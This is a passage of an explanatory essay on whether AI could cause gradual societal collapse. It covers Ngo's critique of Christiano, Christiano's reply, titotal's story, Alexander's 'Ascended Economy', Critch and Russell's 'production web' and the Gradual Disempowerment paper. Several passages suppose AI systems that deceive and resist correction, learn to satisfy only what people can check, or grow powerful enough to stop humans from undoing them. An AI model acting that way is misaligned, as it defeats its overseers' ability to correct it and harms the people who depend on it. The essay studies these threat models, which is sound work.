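Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote a detailed sceptical reply to Christiano's essay. He took the first part of the essay to be about narrow systems trained on measurable targets, so his reply addresses the collapse argument directly.

Ngo argues that the benefits of new technology usually outweigh its harms. Google's search engine, for example, mostly optimises easily measured quantities, but it still gives people far better access to information than they had before. People also tend to restrict uses of technology that turn out to be harmful, and a slow catastrophe would give them an unusually strong reason to do so.

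He then questions whether a narrow system could overcome that response. Christiano expects that corporations will end up extorting people and that law enforcement agencies will hide their own failures. To get good at extortion, a system would have to learn from events months after its actions, such as an arrest, and outwit people trying to stop it. Ngo argues that this takes reasoning about as broad as a human's. A system with that ability could also learn a loosely worded goal, so its owner would no longer need to give it a crude metric. If it deceived people and resisted correction anyway, it would be a misaligned general AI, which the claim about narrow systems doesn't cover.

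Ngo also doubts that competition would force firms to take such risks. The largest technology companies have plenty of spare cash, governments can punish them, and banks and hospitals already face heavy regulation. He expects millions of systems with different simple goals to mostly cancel each other out. That is less convincing where the goals are the same, because the effects add up if, for example, every retailer's software cuts labour costs.

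Economies also have defences that don't depend on anyone understanding the whole problem.

- *Substitution*: people switch to something else. Germany bought more than half of its imported gas from Russia in 2021 and almost none by the end of 2022. Some industry leaders had predicted disaster, but households and firms used less gas, importers found other suppliers, and the country had only a mild downturn.
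- *Redundancy*: spare capacity keeps essential services going. Hospitals that lost their computers in July 2024 could go back to paper records for a few days.
- *Bankruptcy*: someone else can take over a failed firm's assets, as with Wiener's bottle factory.
- *Regulation*: a government can ban a harmful practice for every firm at once, so that no firm loses customers by stopping. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit these gases in 1987, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

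These defences have limits. Substitution requires an alternative, and nobody can quickly replace a generation of radiologists. Redundancy is the first thing firms cut when they pursue the lowest cost. Bankruptcy works badly when so many firms fail together that few solvent buyers remain. Regulation took 13 years for ozone depletion and most of a century for leaded petrol.

#### A scenario without capable AI

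The blogger titotal wrote a story in which these defences fail even though the AI is mediocre. A company replaces its architects with a chatbot that produces attractive but terrible buildings. Developers buy the designs because they are cheap, and tenants put up with black mould and huge cooling bills because housing is scarce. Other industries copy the approach, and companies dismiss the experts who could have warned people. Blackouts and shortages follow. Finally, an AI warning system mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

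The architecture part of the story shows how a bad product can survive because the person who chooses the building doesn't have to live in it. But the damage spreads only if AI companies also control most of the media and politicians of both parties profit from those companies. Nuclear weapons cause the final collapse. Titotal calls the scenario very unlikely and offers it as an illustration of present worries.

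One of the real incidents behind the story was corrected much faster. An American charity for people with eating disorders replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot, then withdrew it shortly after it advised users to lose weight. But that advice was easy to recognise as harmful, while a slightly worse building or diagnosis may go unnoticed for years.

#### Christiano's answer

Christiano replied to Ngo that he had never meant to limit his argument to narrow systems or to systems without their own goals. He compared Facebook's feed to a toaster, because it affects the world but doesn't choose its actions for their long-term consequences. He thought the danger came from AI that can plan over long periods, and agreed that reasoning that doesn't steer the future in this way isn't a concern. Ngo then withdrew his full endorsement of the criticism because it was aimed at a position Christiano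 didn't hold, though it still applies to anyone who does.

They still disagreed about more capable systems. Ngo distinguished the easily collected feedback that developers use to train a system from the slower, more demanding checks they can make after deploying it. A firm might train an assistant on customers' ratings and then check a year later whether the customers were better off. Ngo thought such checks would usually reveal a system that was only good at earning ratings. Christiano expected developers to select systems that pass the later checks too. The systems might then learn to satisfy whatever people can check, which isn't the same as what people want.

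Ngo also asked why people couldn't replace bad systems with better ones. Christiano answered that they might run out of time, because he thought technological change could speed up enormously within a few years of the first serious efforts to fix the problem. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he added that people would eventually have no alternative to the automated economy, and that it would be powerful enough to stop them from undoing it. Both reasons depend on AI that can do most of what people do.

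### If firms stop needing people

Scott Alexander's blog post *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes a hypothetical company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent program, and each change raises its profit. An automated fund then buys the company, which starts making batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If every industry automated in this way, the economy could keep growing without serving anyone.

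Alexander raises objections to his own story. Companies begin by selling to people or to other companies that do, so nobody has a reason to pay for an economy that serves no one. Such an economy could still arise by accident if a steel company and a company that makes mining robots came to trade only with each other. It could also arise if each company in a long chain served its customers slightly imperfectly. If every link were 99% faithful and the errors multiplied, the hundredth would be only about 37% faithful to what people wanted. He doubts any of this will happen, because he expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone could build a whole economy around ordinary AI.

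Critch and Russell call a group of automated companies that can supply each other's needs a "production web". In their story, people are better off at first, since goods become cheap and workers receive generous severance pay. Companies that keep human staff can't match the prices of their automated competitors and go out of business. The automated companies learned their goals by imitating business leaders. Once they no longer depend on people, trading with each other gives them no reason to protect farmland or drinking water. By the time people agree that the companies are doing harm, everyone relies on those companies for food and other basic needs. Even a successful shutdown means decades of hardship and possibly famine.

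*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed version of this idea. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work to function. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. If AI replaced most human work, people would lose much of their income and could no longer threaten to withhold their labour. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

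Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people become richer but have less and less influence. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while people's share falls from 60% to 10%. Their income rises from 60 to 100, but they now direct only a tenth of all spending. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't meet their basic needs because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. If land and energy became five times as expensive, an income of 100 would buy only as much as 20 did before.

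These scenarios conflict with premise 3, because the firms in them no longer depend on people. While firms depend on people, an economy that ruins its workers and customers can't last long. Kulveit and colleagues note that even the worst regimes of the past relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. In their scenario, this limit on how badly a system can treat people disappears, so the economy could survive and even grow while the people in it went hungry.

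Absolute disempowerment would count as societal collapse. But it would require AI that can build factories, repair power lines, run companies and make most of the decisions that people make now. Even many scheduling programs that cut staff can't do this together if people still have to drive the trucks and mend the machines.

Dependence on people could also decline one group at a time. A retailer might no longer need cashiers but still need electricians, so it would lose little by harming the cashiers. The cashiers would then have to rely on their votes, the law and other people's willingness to help. Oil-producing states are a rough precedent for governments that need little from most of their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to make governments less democratic. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it discovered its large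 oil fields in 1969, and it has put much of the income into a public fund.
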